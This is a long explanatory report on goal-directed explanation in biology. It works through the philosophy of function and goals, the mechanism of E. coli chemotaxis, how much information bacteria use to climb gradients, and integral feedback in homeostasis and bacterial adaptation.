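# Goal-directed explanation in biology where mechanisms are well understood

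## Goals, functions and mechanisms: the terms of the question

Goal-directed explanation in biology explains what a living thing does by the goal it serves. For example, *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swims by turning long filaments, swims toward higher concentrations of nutrients in order to reach food. A biologist can also describe the mechanism behind this movement. When nutrient molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane, the enzyme CheA passes fewer phosphate groups to the protein CheY. Less phosphate-carrying CheY then reaches the motors that turn the filaments, so the cell swims straight for longer before it changes direction. Biologists accept both accounts, and the question is what someone who already knows the mechanism learns from the goal-directed explanation.

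People have argued over versions of this question since antiquity. Aristotle counted the end for which a thing exists, its "final cause", among its causes. In the seventeenth century Descartes, Boyle and others tried to explain all change by matter in motion, largely in reaction to Aristotle. Darwin's theory of natural selection then explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings without a designer. His contemporaries disagreed over whether he had removed purpose from biology or restored it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* recounts. Molecular biology has since identified the parts of biological mechanisms, almost completely for a few behaviors, which makes the question sharper.

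### Function, goal and mechanism

A teleological explanation accounts for something by naming the end it serves (*telos* is Greek for "end" or "goal"). It may explain a behavior, or the existence, form or location of a thing. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, distinguishes such explanations by their reference to a later state that the thing being explained tends to bring about. In biology, they mostly refer to functions or goals.

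A function is what a trait or part is for. On the common evolutionary view, it is the effect for which natural selection favored the trait. Hearts pump blood and also make a throbbing sound, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is a function. Functions also set a standard that a part can fail to meet, as when a diseased kidney fails to filter the blood although filtering remains its function. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a rival view, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of history. Cummins accepted the drawback that a heart too damaged to pump adequately would lack the function of pumping rather than malfunction.

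A goal is an end state toward which people describe a process or behavior as directed. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) uses "goal attribution" for any statement of the form "the goal of x is y", where x is usually a behavior or process but sometimes a whole organism.

A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and organization together produce some phenomenon. By design, the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) does not require the phenomenon to be useful, so the greenhouse effect has a mechanism even though it serves no end. But every mechanism is the mechanism *of* something, and the choice of phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. CheY is part of the mechanism of gradient-climbing because it carries the signal to the motors, while the enzymes that copy the cell's DNA are not, though they are in the same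 cell. Listing the parts of this mechanism therefore requires first choosing movement toward nutrients as the phenomenon to explain.

### Wright's plankton

Goal and function often coincide. "The goal of the bird's dance is to attract mates" and "the function of the bird's dance is to attract mates" mean nearly the same thing. But some things that have a function cannot have a goal. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not a process or an activity. A speaker can also attribute a behavior's goal to the animal, describing the goal of the swallow's migration as the swallow's goal in flying south, but cannot always do the same with a function.

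The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a behavior's goal can differ from its function. His example was freshwater plankton that change depth over the course of the day. Wright held that the goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can establish by using lamps to vary the light independently of the time of day. The function is to keep the oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

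Okasha agrees that light is the main cue to which the plankton respond, but considers oxygen an unlikely candidate for the benefit, for which the leading hypothesis is escape from predators. *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* gives a similar picture: the animals sink by day, away from ultraviolet light and predators that hunt by sight, and rise at night to feed in warmer, richer water. Wright's description of the goal is also a little too simple, because the behavior is closer to keeping light below a limit than to holding a value constant. According to *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, marine plankton commonly stay below the depth at which light reaches a certain threshold, and they adjust as that depth shifts, even when a cloud passes.

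Wright's distinction still holds. The plankton move in response to light, and this response probably benefits them because it helps them avoid predators. If light is the cue, a lamp over a tank with no fish should still send the plankton down, even though they would be no safer there.

Wright thought that a function might also differ from a goal by being a further *consequence* of it. Okasha doubts this. If a behavior achieves a goal, and the goal in turn brings about some benefit, then reaching the goal also enhances fitness and could equally be called the function. Which of the two we choose is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function separate cleanly only in cases like the plankton's, where the benefit merely accompanies what the behavior tracks. In *E. coli*, climbing the gradient seems to lead directly to more nutrients and then to faster growth, so the goal and function of the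 behavior can usually be treated as the same.

### The two old worries

Scientists have distrusted goals for two main reasons. One is that explaining behavior by its goal seems to make a later event cause an earlier one. The cell reaches the food after it swims, so reaching the food cannot have caused the swimming. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thought that scientists reject teleology because they equate it with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". The difficulty is plainer when the goal is never reached. A salmon may swim back toward the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, and then there is no arrival that could have caused the swimming.

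The other worry is about minds, and it arises from the usual answer to the worry about time. When a person exercises for the sake of her health, her thought of being healthy comes before the exercise and helps to cause it. The same answer for *E. coli* would require a single cell to think of food. Thomas Aquinas argued that a mind must direct mindless things that act for an end, as an archer directs an arrow, and he concluded that the mind was God's. Biologists cannot use that answer, and they have no better one if goals always need minds.

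The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why teleology remained controversial in biology: it was suspected of invoking a special life force, requiring backward causation, attributing minds, and conflicting with mechanistic explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the list, the conflict with mechanism follows from the life force and the backward causation. If that is right, an account of goals that needs neither is compatible with a complete mechanistic explanation. It is harder to determine whether such an account would explain anything that the mechanism does not.

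Several accounts try to explain goal-directed behavior without appealing to a future cause or a mind. Charles Taylor in 1964 and Wright in 1976 offered a formula, which Koons (1998) states as follows: a behavior occurs for the sake of a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs *because* it has that tendency. The tendency exists at the time of the behavior, so the formula mentions no future event as a cause, and it applies to the salmon whose stream is gone. Nissen (2022), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, replies that Wright's analysis does not remove the threat of reverse causation. For the "because" to hold, some earlier event has to connect the tendency with the present behavior, and the formula does not supply one.

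Natural selection can explain goal-directed behavior through causes that come before it. Cells that climbed gradients in the past fed better and left more descendants, which inherited the equipment for climbing. The success of those earlier swims explains the present one. Mayr preferred to appeal to a program inside the organism, which exists before the behavior begins. He used the word "teleonomic", from a term that the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had introduced in 1958 to describe the goal-directedness of organisms without claiming that evolution has a plan.

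### Three senses of a known mechanism

People who call a mechanism "known" may mean that researchers have listed every part, can predict every movement, or understand why its parts, arranged as they are, produce its behavior. Researchers can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried out the gap between having the parts and understanding them. They took a classic computer chip, on which they could run any experiment they liked, and applied to it the methods that neuroscientists use to analyze data from brains. Since engineers already understand the chip, there was a right answer to compare with. The methods turned up structure in the data but did not recover how the chip processes information. Something similar has happened with the crawling cells of more complex organisms. Simmchen, Gordon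 and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective on Interdisciplinary Approaches on Chemotaxis*, report that in twenty years biologists have described more of the signaling pathways in such cells, and still have little fundamental understanding of how a cell reads a gradient. (Chemotaxis is the movement of a cell up or down a gradient of a chemical.)

Bacterial chemotaxis is a good example of a well-understood mechanism. Simmchen and colleagues consider it to have been "more or less solved" even two decades ago, with models so accurate that a mismatch with experiment usually points to undiscovered biology. These models predict statistics, such as how fast a population drifts up a gradient, rather than every movement, because *E. coli* picks each new direction more or less at random. More detail does not always bring more insight. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data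 for run-and-tumble dynamics* mentions a model of the cell's internal chemistry with 158 differential equations, but adds that one or two are often enough for the signaling that mainly governs how the cell moves.

Researchers had long known the proteins involved in bacterial chemotaxis and what each does in an ordinary cell, but the common view of which ones chemotaxis requires was wrong. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, deleted chemotaxis genes from *E. coli* and let the resulting strains evolve through 30 rounds of selection for spreading through soft agar. Strains without the core signaling proteins never recovered, but a strain without CheR recovered to about half the spread of normal cells. CheR is one of two enzymes that readjust the receptors after a stimulus. The delay in that readjustment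 gives the cell a short memory, which it uses to compare the present concentration with the recent past. Biologists had generally assumed that a swimming bacterium needs this memory to climb a gradient, but the evolved strain drifted up gradients in both liquid and agar, apparently without it.

The claim that a known mechanism leaves a goal with nothing to explain is therefore three claims, depending on what "known" means. If it means having a list of parts, the claim is weak, since someone could have the whole list and not know that the cells end up near food. If it means being able to predict the behavior perfectly, that person would know where the cells end up, but perhaps not why so many different starting points lead there. The goal statement needs justification only if "known" means understanding how the parts produce the behavior, and biologists come about as close to that with *E.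 coli* as with any organism.

### Whether biologists talk this way

All of this assumes that biologists use goal language, which needs some qualification. The word "function" is everywhere in biology, but "goal-directed" is not a technical term there. Okasha searched the Web of Science, an index of research articles, for "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in titles, abstracts and keywords from 1900 to 2021. Of the 14,105 results, 198, or about 1.4 percent, were in biology journals. Neuroscience and psychology had the largest share. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise observes that contemporary biology describes much of what Aristotle called final causation in terms of function.

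A word search misses many cases because a writer can attribute a goal without using the word. Berg (2000), in *Motile Behavior of Bacteria*, gives the width of the cell's motors as 45 nanometers and, in the same paragraph, has the cell "deciding whether life is getting better or worse". Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim* describes the cell's alternation of straight runs and random turns as a "strategy" and calls *E. coli* an optimist. These are jokes, so stronger evidence comes from a serious abstract by Simmchen and colleagues, nineteen specialists, in which living things must migrate "to find favourable conditions". Behaviorist psychologists once tried to give up such language altogether, but Krohs (2023), in *Function*, reports that biology abandoned the attempt as unconvincing. The premise therefore holds in a modest form. Biologists habitually describe behavior by its end, but they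 have no agreed theory of goals. Okasha counts the lack of a technical term among his reasons for taking seriously the view that observers project goals onto nature.

He also separates three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. In physiology and behavior, the goal is the end point of a process, such as a bacterium's swimming, the regulation of body temperature or the growth of a tadpole into a frog. In the study of animal minds, "goal-directed" has a narrower meaning: the behavior must come from the animal's mental representation of the goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson tests for this by spoiling a reward that a rat has learned to get by pressing a lever. If the rat keeps pressing, the behavior is a habit. An insect that flies toward light has a goal in the physiologist's sense but usually not in the psychologist's. In evolutionary reasoning, biologists treat an organism as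 if it were an agent trying to reproduce. They write, for example, that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Biologists who write this need not believe that bees want anything, because they are using it as shorthand for why the behavior evolved.

"*E. coli* swims up the gradient in order to reach food" can be read in three ways. A few biologists would defend it as a claim about something like a mind; Dennis Bray has credited single cells with a kind of "knowledge" of their surroundings. An evolutionary biologist may mean only that climbing gradients helped the cell's ancestors to reproduce. A physiologist uses the sentence to describe the swimming itself, the process that the receptors, CheY and the motors carry out. This report is about the physiologist's reading.

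## How a bacterium climbs a chemical gradient

*E. coli* swims in a nearly straight line for about a second, tumbles on the spot, and sets off again in a largely random direction. It cannot steer, but it still ends up near nutrients because its straight stretches, called runs, last a little longer when they happen to lead up the gradient.

### Runs and tumbles

In 1972 the biophysicists Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a microscope that tracked them in three dimensions. One of their tracks, which Lecuit reprints in *Cellular Motility*, lasts 29.5 seconds and contains 26 runs. The cell swam an average of 21 micrometers per second, about ten times its own length, and its longest run lasted 3.6 seconds. Tumbles are much shorter, about a tenth of a second on average according to Berg (1988).

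Short runs were more common than long ones, as if a run were equally likely to end at any moment, however long it had already lasted. The new direction after a tumble depended partly on the old one. After the shortest tumbles, cells had turned by 62 degrees on average, whereas a completely random choice would give 90. Cells also drifted off course during runs, because collisions with water molecules turned them by about 30 degrees in a second. After ten seconds a cell has mostly lost its original heading, so a measurement of whether a run leads up the gradient is useful only if it takes a few seconds at most.

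A small bias in the length of runs is enough to move a cell up a gradient. Suppose, to simplify, that a cell can swim only straight up or straight down, and that its upward runs last 1.08 seconds on average and its downward runs 0.92 seconds. In two seconds, an average run each way takes it as far up as 0.16 seconds of steady upward swimming would, so it drifts upward at 8 percent of its swimming speed.

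### Comparing the present with the recent past

For runs to last longer on the way up, something in the cell has to differ between swimming up and swimming down. Telling the two directions apart by comparing the concentrations at its two ends would be hard for a cell two micrometers long, as Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. In a gradient that falls off over 20 millimeters, the two concentrations differ by one part in 10,000. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, only about 60 attractant molecules would be close to each end, and that number would vary by about 8 through chance alone.

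Macnab and Koshland therefore tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They used *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli* that swims in the same way. Their device mixed the bacteria with a second liquid in about 0.2 seconds, which moved the cells from one uniform concentration of the amino acid serine to another. By the time they observed the cells, the concentration was the same everywhere, so a cell that compared its two ends would have behaved normally.

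When serine rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly, and after some increases this lasted as long as five minutes. When it fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently and took about 12 seconds to recover. Mixing without a change in concentration had no effect. Two observers who did not know which change the cells had undergone identified it correctly in all 15 cases.

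Macnab and Koshland concluded that the cell has some kind of "memory" (their quotation marks). They worked out that this would require a fast response that reflects the present concentration and an opposing slow response that reflects the past. They did not yet know which molecules were involved.

### From receptor to motor

The fast response starts at the receptors, which sit in tightly packed arrays. The two most common types are Tar, which binds aspartate, and Tsr, which binds serine. A receptor switches between an active form, which stimulates CheA, and an inactive form. Attractants favor the inactive form, so CheA passes fewer phosphate groups to CheY when more attractant is bound.

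CheY with a phosphate group (CheY-P) diffuses through the cell to the motors. While the motors turn counterclockwise, their filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward. When CheY-P binds to a motor, the motor becomes more likely to switch to clockwise rotation, which breaks up the bundle and makes the cell tumble.

Another protein, CheZ, constantly removes phosphate groups from CheY. Without CheZ, a drop in CheA's activity would make little difference at first, because the existing CheY-P would linger. Motors in normal cells respond to a change in attractant in about 0.2 seconds, but motors in mutants without CheZ take much longer.

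The slow response is a chemical change to the receptors. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Methyl groups favor the receptor's active form, so they counteract the attractant. CheA also passes phosphates to CheB, which makes CheB work faster. When CheA is less active, CheB therefore removes methyl groups more slowly, and they build up.

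### One rise in aspartate, step by step

Suppose a cell has been swimming in 1 micromolar aspartate for some time and tumbles about once a second. The concentration then rises to 1.1 micromolar and stays there.

More Tar receptors now hold an aspartate molecule, so more of the array is inactive and CheA passes fewer phosphates to CheY. CheZ keeps removing them at the same rate per molecule of CheY-P, so within a few tenths of a second the cell contains less CheY-P. Each motor is then less likely to switch to clockwise rotation. If the tumble rate falls from 1 per second to 0.8 per second, the average wait for the next tumble grows from 1 to 1.25 seconds. Nothing in the cell sets a time for that tumble. The cell may still tumble immediately, but this is less likely than before.

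The effect of a small stimulus is hard to see in any one run. Park et al. (2010), in *Interdependence of behavioural variability*, exposed cells to 10 nanomolar aspartate, close to the lowest concentration the system can detect. The next counterclockwise intervals were only slightly longer than the ones before.

Meanwhile, the receptors gain methyl groups, because CheR keeps adding them while CheB, which now receives fewer phosphates, removes fewer. The receptors become active again despite the extra aspartate, and CheA activity, CheY-P levels and the tumbling rate return almost exactly to their earlier values. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured a typical adjustment time of 7.4 seconds in 1 micromolar aspartate.

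During those seconds, binding reflects the present concentration while methylation still matches the earlier one. CheA's activity depends on both and is low when the concentration has risen. Macnab and Koshland had described this opposition between a fast and a slow response. When a cell swims down a gradient, its receptors carry more methyl groups than they would after adapting to the present concentration, so CheA is more active, CheY-P accumulates and the cell tumbles sooner.

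### How much information a cell gets

One way to assess how well the system works is to measure information in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To know before every tumble whether it was going up or down the gradient, a cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, first calculated how fast a cell could climb if it received information at a given rate. Their limit is

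*v*<sub>d</sub> / *v*<sub>0</sub> ≤ *F* × √(ln 2 × *I* / 12*D*<sub>r</sub>)

Here *v*<sub>d</sub> is the drift speed up the gradient, *v*<sub>0</sub> the swimming speed, *I* the information rate in bits per second, and *D*<sub>r</sub> a measure of how quickly collisions with water molecules turn the cell. *F* depends on how often and how sharply the cell tumbles, and for a typical cell it was 0.53. Because of the square root, a cell with a quarter of the information rate can climb half as fast.

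They then measured both sides of the formula. To measure the information rate, they fixed 442 cells in place and raised and lowered the attractant concentration by 10 percent, ten times each, while fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ showed CheA's activity. They also recorded random fluctuations in that activity in 262 cells at constant concentration, and tracked free-swimming cells to learn what concentration changes a cell would meet. To measure the drift speed, they tracked cells in four gradients. In the steepest, the concentration around a cell swimming straight up the gradient would rise by just under 1 percent per second.

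The cells received very little information, from about 0.002 bits per second in the shallowest gradient to about 0.035 in the steepest, where they drifted upward at about 8 percent of their swimming speed. Overall, they climbed at 66 percent (±5 points) of the maximum speed that their information allowed. Although almost every tumble is close to a guess, a cell can climb with so little information because the slight advantage of each run adds up over many runs.

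In a later study, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (*Nature Physics*, January 2026), Mattingly and colleagues asked why cells do not get more information. Attractant molecules reach the cell by diffusion, at random moments, and a sensor can do no better than register every arrival. In 1977 Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this limit. Mattingly and colleagues compared the information in the arrivals with the information in CheA's activity, counting only information about the current rate of change in concentration. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at most about 1.4 percent of the available information. In the steepest gradient they considered, it carried up to 10 percent, because even a poor sensor can detect the change fairly well there.

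Most of the information is therefore lost between the arriving molecules and CheA, and the cell makes good use of what remains. Evidence from the motors supports this. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) treats a cell's several motors as separate readings of the same internal state. It estimates that the motors can transmit much more information than the receptors supply in weak gradients.

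Researchers disagree about whether the loss makes *E. coli* bad at chemotaxis. In simulations, ideal cells that used every arriving molecule climbed a few times faster, according to a commentary on the work, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026). In a later paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres (2026) argues that inefficient sensing need not mean poor climbing. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, and in shallow gradients these errors cancel on average. Larger cells, such as slime molds, estimate the direction of the gradient and then move that way, so an error sends them off course.

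The two positions seem largely compatible. Endres's argument shows that noise need not slow a cell whose tumbling responds to the gradient with a given strength. It leaves open whether a cell with better sensors could respond more strongly and climb faster. But more information does not guarantee better navigation. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, found that the cell in their model navigated poorly when its response was too strong, even though a lot of information flowed.

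### What is still not understood

Biologists do not know why the receptor array is so noisy. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons: the system has to work over a wide range of concentrations, it has to serve several types of receptor at once, better sensing may take too much energy, or natural selection may have favored some other ability, such as staying near a peak once the cell has reached it.

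How the array amplifies small changes is not well understood. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (Yuan, 2026) describes new evidence that the arrays operate near a critical point, where receptors tend to switch together, and that some disorder in the array lets it combine strong amplification with a fast response. It is also unclear how CheA's activity, which varies smoothly, controls with so little loss motors that can only turn one way or the other. The evolved strain without CheR drifts up gradients apparently without the usual memory, which suggests that the standard account covers only one of the ways these proteins can produce climbing.

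These gaps mostly concern how well the mechanism works and why it evolved as it did. The basic explanation of why cells end up higher in the gradient does not depend on filling these gaps.

### The words in the papers

Research papers describe almost every step of this process in words that also apply to people. Most of the words have a plain equivalent.

| What happens | Word in the papers | Plain equivalent |
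|---|---|---|
| The concentration changes as the cell swims | "signal" | rate of change of the logarithm of concentration |
| Methylation lags behind binding | "memory" | methylation that still matches an earlier concentration |
| A run ends | "decision" | a random switch whose probability depends on CheY-P |
| Past concentrations affect tumbling | "strategy" | rule linking past concentrations to the tumble rate |
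| The cells move up the gradient | "performance" | drift speed |
| The cells collect near an attractant | "seek" | accumulate near |

Biologists could drop the words "signal", "memory" and "decision" without losing anything. Mattingly and colleagues define their signal by the formula in the table. Biologists now know about methylation, so they can name it where Macnab and Koshland had to write "memory". Macnab and Koshland objected to calling tumbling an "avoidance response", because the cell's new direction is random. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a mathematical review, would replace "chemotaxis" with "chemokinesis", which means that a chemical changes how fast a cell moves or how often it turns, but it also lists "the purposes of taxis", among them movement toward food.

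"Seek" is harder to replace. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, write of a "food-seeking bacterium". A 1989 paper by Richard Marken and William Powers, excerpted in Marken's *Mind Readings*, uses the more guarded "apparent goal-seeking". "Accumulate near" could replace it, but that would also be true of cells that drifted there on a current. It leaves out that these cells would head back if pushed away.

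Calling a behavior a "strategy" implies that there are other ways of doing the same thing. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (Chen, Leighton and colleagues, 2026) reports groups of *E. coli* that climbed gradients about equally well with different patterns of running and tumbling, and calls these patterns distinct strategies. "Rule" would describe each pattern just as well, but would not convey that the patterns are alternative ways to climb.

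Replacing "performance" with "drift speed" in every paper would leave the numbers unchanged, but it would remove the reason for measuring drift speed rather than, say, the number of tumbles per minute. Mattingly and colleagues gave that reason in 2021: "the goal of chemotaxis is to climb chemical gradients". A different goal would call for a different measurement. Das and ten Wolde note that cells may also need to stay near a peak, and they score a model cell on that task by how little its position varies around the peak. If selection has favored staying at peaks, a low drift speed is weaker evidence that the system works badly.

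The word "goal" itself is easy to avoid. In an early version of their second study, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) wrote that "the goal of the chemotaxis system" is to move up a gradient, and concluded from this which information matters to the cell. The corresponding passage in the 2025 version begins "To climb chemical gradients, *E. coli* must encode information". They no longer use the word "goal" there, but they still name an end and infer from it what the cell needs.

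### The useless attractant

In the 2021 experiment, the cells climbed a gradient of α-methyl-aspartate (MeAsp), a modified form of aspartate that attracts *E. coli* but that the cells cannot metabolize. MeAsp is convenient in the laboratory because cells consume ordinary aspartate and so alter the gradient. For this reason, the later experiments with aspartate needed sparse cells and, for fixed cells, a constant flow of fresh liquid.

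In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that bacteria's attraction to a chemical does not depend on whether they can use it as food. In the experiments that Lecuit reprints, he put the tip of a thin tube containing a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli* and counted the bacteria inside the tube after an hour. Mutants that lacked the three enzymes needed to metabolize the sugar galactose still swam toward it in large numbers. Glycerol, on which *E. coli* grows well, attracted none, while glucose drew about 187,000 cells into the tube. Serine was a strong attractant, but pyruvate, which the cell makes from serine and readily uses, was not. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves and not the energy gained from metabolizing them.

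Descriptions of chemotaxis give different goals for a cell that swims up a gradient of MeAsp. The Dutch research council NWO (2015) describes the pathway as the network that *E. coli* "uses to find food". According to *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026), cells move "to maximize chemoattractant intake". Mattingly and colleagues treat climbing the gradient as the goal. All three descriptions can be true in a gradient of aspartate, but in a gradient of MeAsp the cell climbs and finds no food.

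Treating food as the goal fits the cell's behavior badly. It implies that a cell climbing a gradient of MeAsp, which it cannot eat, is failing, yet every part of the pathway works as it does in aspartate. Cells that need food also ignore glycerol, which they can eat. Chemotaxis does help bacteria grow where nutrients are unevenly spread, and that benefit probably explains why *E. coli* has receptors for aspartate at all.

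MeAsp and aspartate both bind to Tar and have the same effect on CheA, so nothing in the pathway distinguishes them. The goal could still be MeAsp itself, but then the cell would have a different goal in each gradient.

Receptor binding is common to both cases but still seems a poor candidate for the goal. A steady level of binding soon stops affecting tumbling, because methylation compensates for it. In the data Endres discusses, MeAsp also acts through Tar at lower concentrations and mainly through Tsr at higher ones, so binding to any one receptor would not serve as the goal throughout the climb.

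The internal states of the signalling pathway matter because of their effect on the cell's path. If low CheY-P were itself the goal, the best cell would be a mutant without CheY, since it has no CheY-P at all. But that mutant, which Mattingly and colleagues used in 2021 because it never tumbles, does not climb gradients. Low CheA activity is not the goal either, since in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, attractants raise CheA's activity and the cells still climb.

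The goal is best described as a higher concentration of whatever the receptors respond to as an attractant. This description covers both aspartate and MeAsp, and it correctly predicts that cells will swim up a gradient of MeAsp even if that takes them away from glycerol. Getting food is better described as the function. The distinction makes little difference with aspartate, but with MeAsp cells can reach the goal without getting food, just as a lamp over a tank would separate goal from function for Wright's plankton.

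## Homeostasis and feedback control: where the set point lies

A bacterium climbing a gradient moves toward higher concentrations of attractant rather than toward a particular one. The end state in homeostasis looks more definite because physiologists can give it a number. They say the human body defends a temperature of about 37 °C, which suggests that something in the body stores that number and compares the actual temperature with it.

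The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 for the way the body keeps its temperature, blood sugar, blood calcium and other internal conditions within narrow limits despite disturbances. He chose the Greek prefix for "similar" over the one for "same" because these conditions vary a little.

When a dairy cow begins to produce milk, for example, calcium leaves her blood much faster than before, and the drain lasts for months. As her blood calcium falls, her parathyroid glands release more parathyroid hormone, which makes her bones release calcium and her kidneys retain it. The hormone also makes her kidneys produce more of the active form of vitamin D3, which increases the absorption of calcium from food. Within a few days her blood calcium is usually back near its earlier level, although she is still losing calcium in her milk. In some cows the correction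 comes too slowly, and they collapse with milk fever.

This is negative feedback, in which a deviation causes a change that reduces it. The set point is the value the quantity returns to, and the error is the difference between the set point and the current value.

### Two ways to respond to an error

Negative feedback does not always bring a quantity all the way back. Suppose the cow's calcium normally stands at 100 units and milk removes an extra 10 units a day. Under proportional feedback, the response depends only on the present error. In this example, the body adds back half of that morning's error each day. On the first day there is no error yet, so calcium falls to 90. On the second day the body adds 5 units and loses 10, which leaves 85.

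Integral feedback responds to the error accumulated over time. A hypothetical second cow adds back half of the morning's error, as before, plus a tenth of the sum of all the errors so far.

| End of day | Proportional only | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 80.6 | 88.5 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

The first cow's calcium gets stuck at 80. She needs to add 10 units a day to make up for the milk, and her rule adds that much only while the error is 20. If her calcium rose any higher, the response would weaken and her calcium would fall again. The second cow's errors eventually add up to 100, and a tenth of that is 10 units a day, so she can then replace everything the milk removes with no present error. *Integral control*, a short reference entry, explains more generally that proportional control normally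 leaves a lasting error, which engineers remove by adding integral action.

In a real cow, parathyroid hormone roughly follows the present error. Active vitamin D3 builds up for as long as the hormone stays high, so its amount reflects the accumulated error, but only roughly, because the body also breaks it down. The amount of a molecule is an exact running total only if the molecule's removal rate does not depend on that amount. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level*, this can happen when the enzyme that removes the molecule is working at full capacity.

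### Why a bacterium's tumbling returns to its old rate

After a rise in attractant, methylation brings an *E. coli* cell's tumbling back to about its old rate. It is harder to see why methylation stops at the right point across a wide range of concentrations. Older models got this result by assuming that the rates of the cell's reactions had exactly the right values.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. They assumed that CheR always works at full speed, so that it adds methyl groups at a fixed rate *r*, and that CheB removes them only from active receptors. If *A* is the amount of active receptor and *A* is fairly low, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate *bA*, where *b* is a constant. The total number of methyl groups, *m*, then changes at the rate

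d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *bA*

Methylation stops changing only when *bA* equals *r*, which means that activity settles at

*A*<sub>s</sub> = *r*/*b*

This formula does not include the attractant concentration. Attractant changes how many receptors are active at a given methylation level, but it does not change *r* or *b*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that CheR adds 10 methyl groups per second and CheB removes 0.1 per second for each active receptor. The two rates balance when 100 receptors are active. If added attractant switches off 20 of them, CheB removes only 8 methyl groups per second, so the receptors gain 2 per second overall and activity recovers. The gain shrinks as activity rises and reaches zero only when 100 receptors are active again. If the attractant had switched off 50 receptors, recovery would have taken longer but still ended at 100 active receptors.

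Since *r* equals *bA*<sub>s</sub>, the equation can also take the form

d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*A*<sub>s</sub> − *A*)

The term in brackets is the error. Methylation rises at a rate proportional to the error, so its total change since the stimulus began is proportional to the accumulated error. This is integral feedback, with the accumulated error stored in the methylation level.

Barkai and Leibler's own equation allows for CheB having a maximum speed. With *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> for the maximum speeds of CheR and CheB, and *K* for the activity at which CheB works at half its maximum, the steady activity is

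*A*<sub>s</sub> = *K* × *V*<sub>R</sub> / (*V*<sub>B</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>)

This requires CheB to have the higher maximum speed, since otherwise methylation would go on rising. The attractant concentration is still absent.

The result depends on the assumption that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course, works through a version in which CheB also removes them from inactive receptors. Attractant increases the number of inactive receptors, so it now affects the rate of removal directly, and the steady activity changes with the attractant concentration. One could choose enzyme amounts that give the same activity at two particular concentrations, but a third would generally give a different activity.

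Barkai and Leibler also simulated a more detailed model with several methylation sites. When they randomly raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80 percent of the altered versions still came within 15 percent of exact adaptation. Adaptation time varied much more.

### The test in living cells

In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, tested the prediction by changing how much of each protein the cells contained. They replaced the gene for CheR with a copy whose output they could control with a chemical. They then added a large dose of aspartate and used video tracking to count tumbles as the cells adapted.

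As the amount of CheR increased from about 0.4 to 6 times normal, the time cells took to recover halfway fell from 23 minutes to about 1 minute, and their steady rate of tumbling rose about threefold. But at each level of CheR, the cells returned to roughly the tumbling rate they had before the aspartate. The ratio of the rates before and after, which would be 1 for exact adaptation, was 0.98 ± 0.05 in normal cells. For the altered cells, Biocircuits gives values between about 0.8 and 1.2, read off the published graph, with no clear trend. Changing the amounts of other proteins, such as CheB and CheZ, gave similar results.

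In another experiment, Alon's group gave cells a shortened CheB that lacks the part that receives phosphates from CheA. These cells still adapted exactly, although many biologists had thought that exact adaptation depended on this feedback from CheA to CheB. The phosphates may help in other ways, but the result fits Barkai and Leibler's proposal that adaptation is exact because CheB acts only on active receptors.

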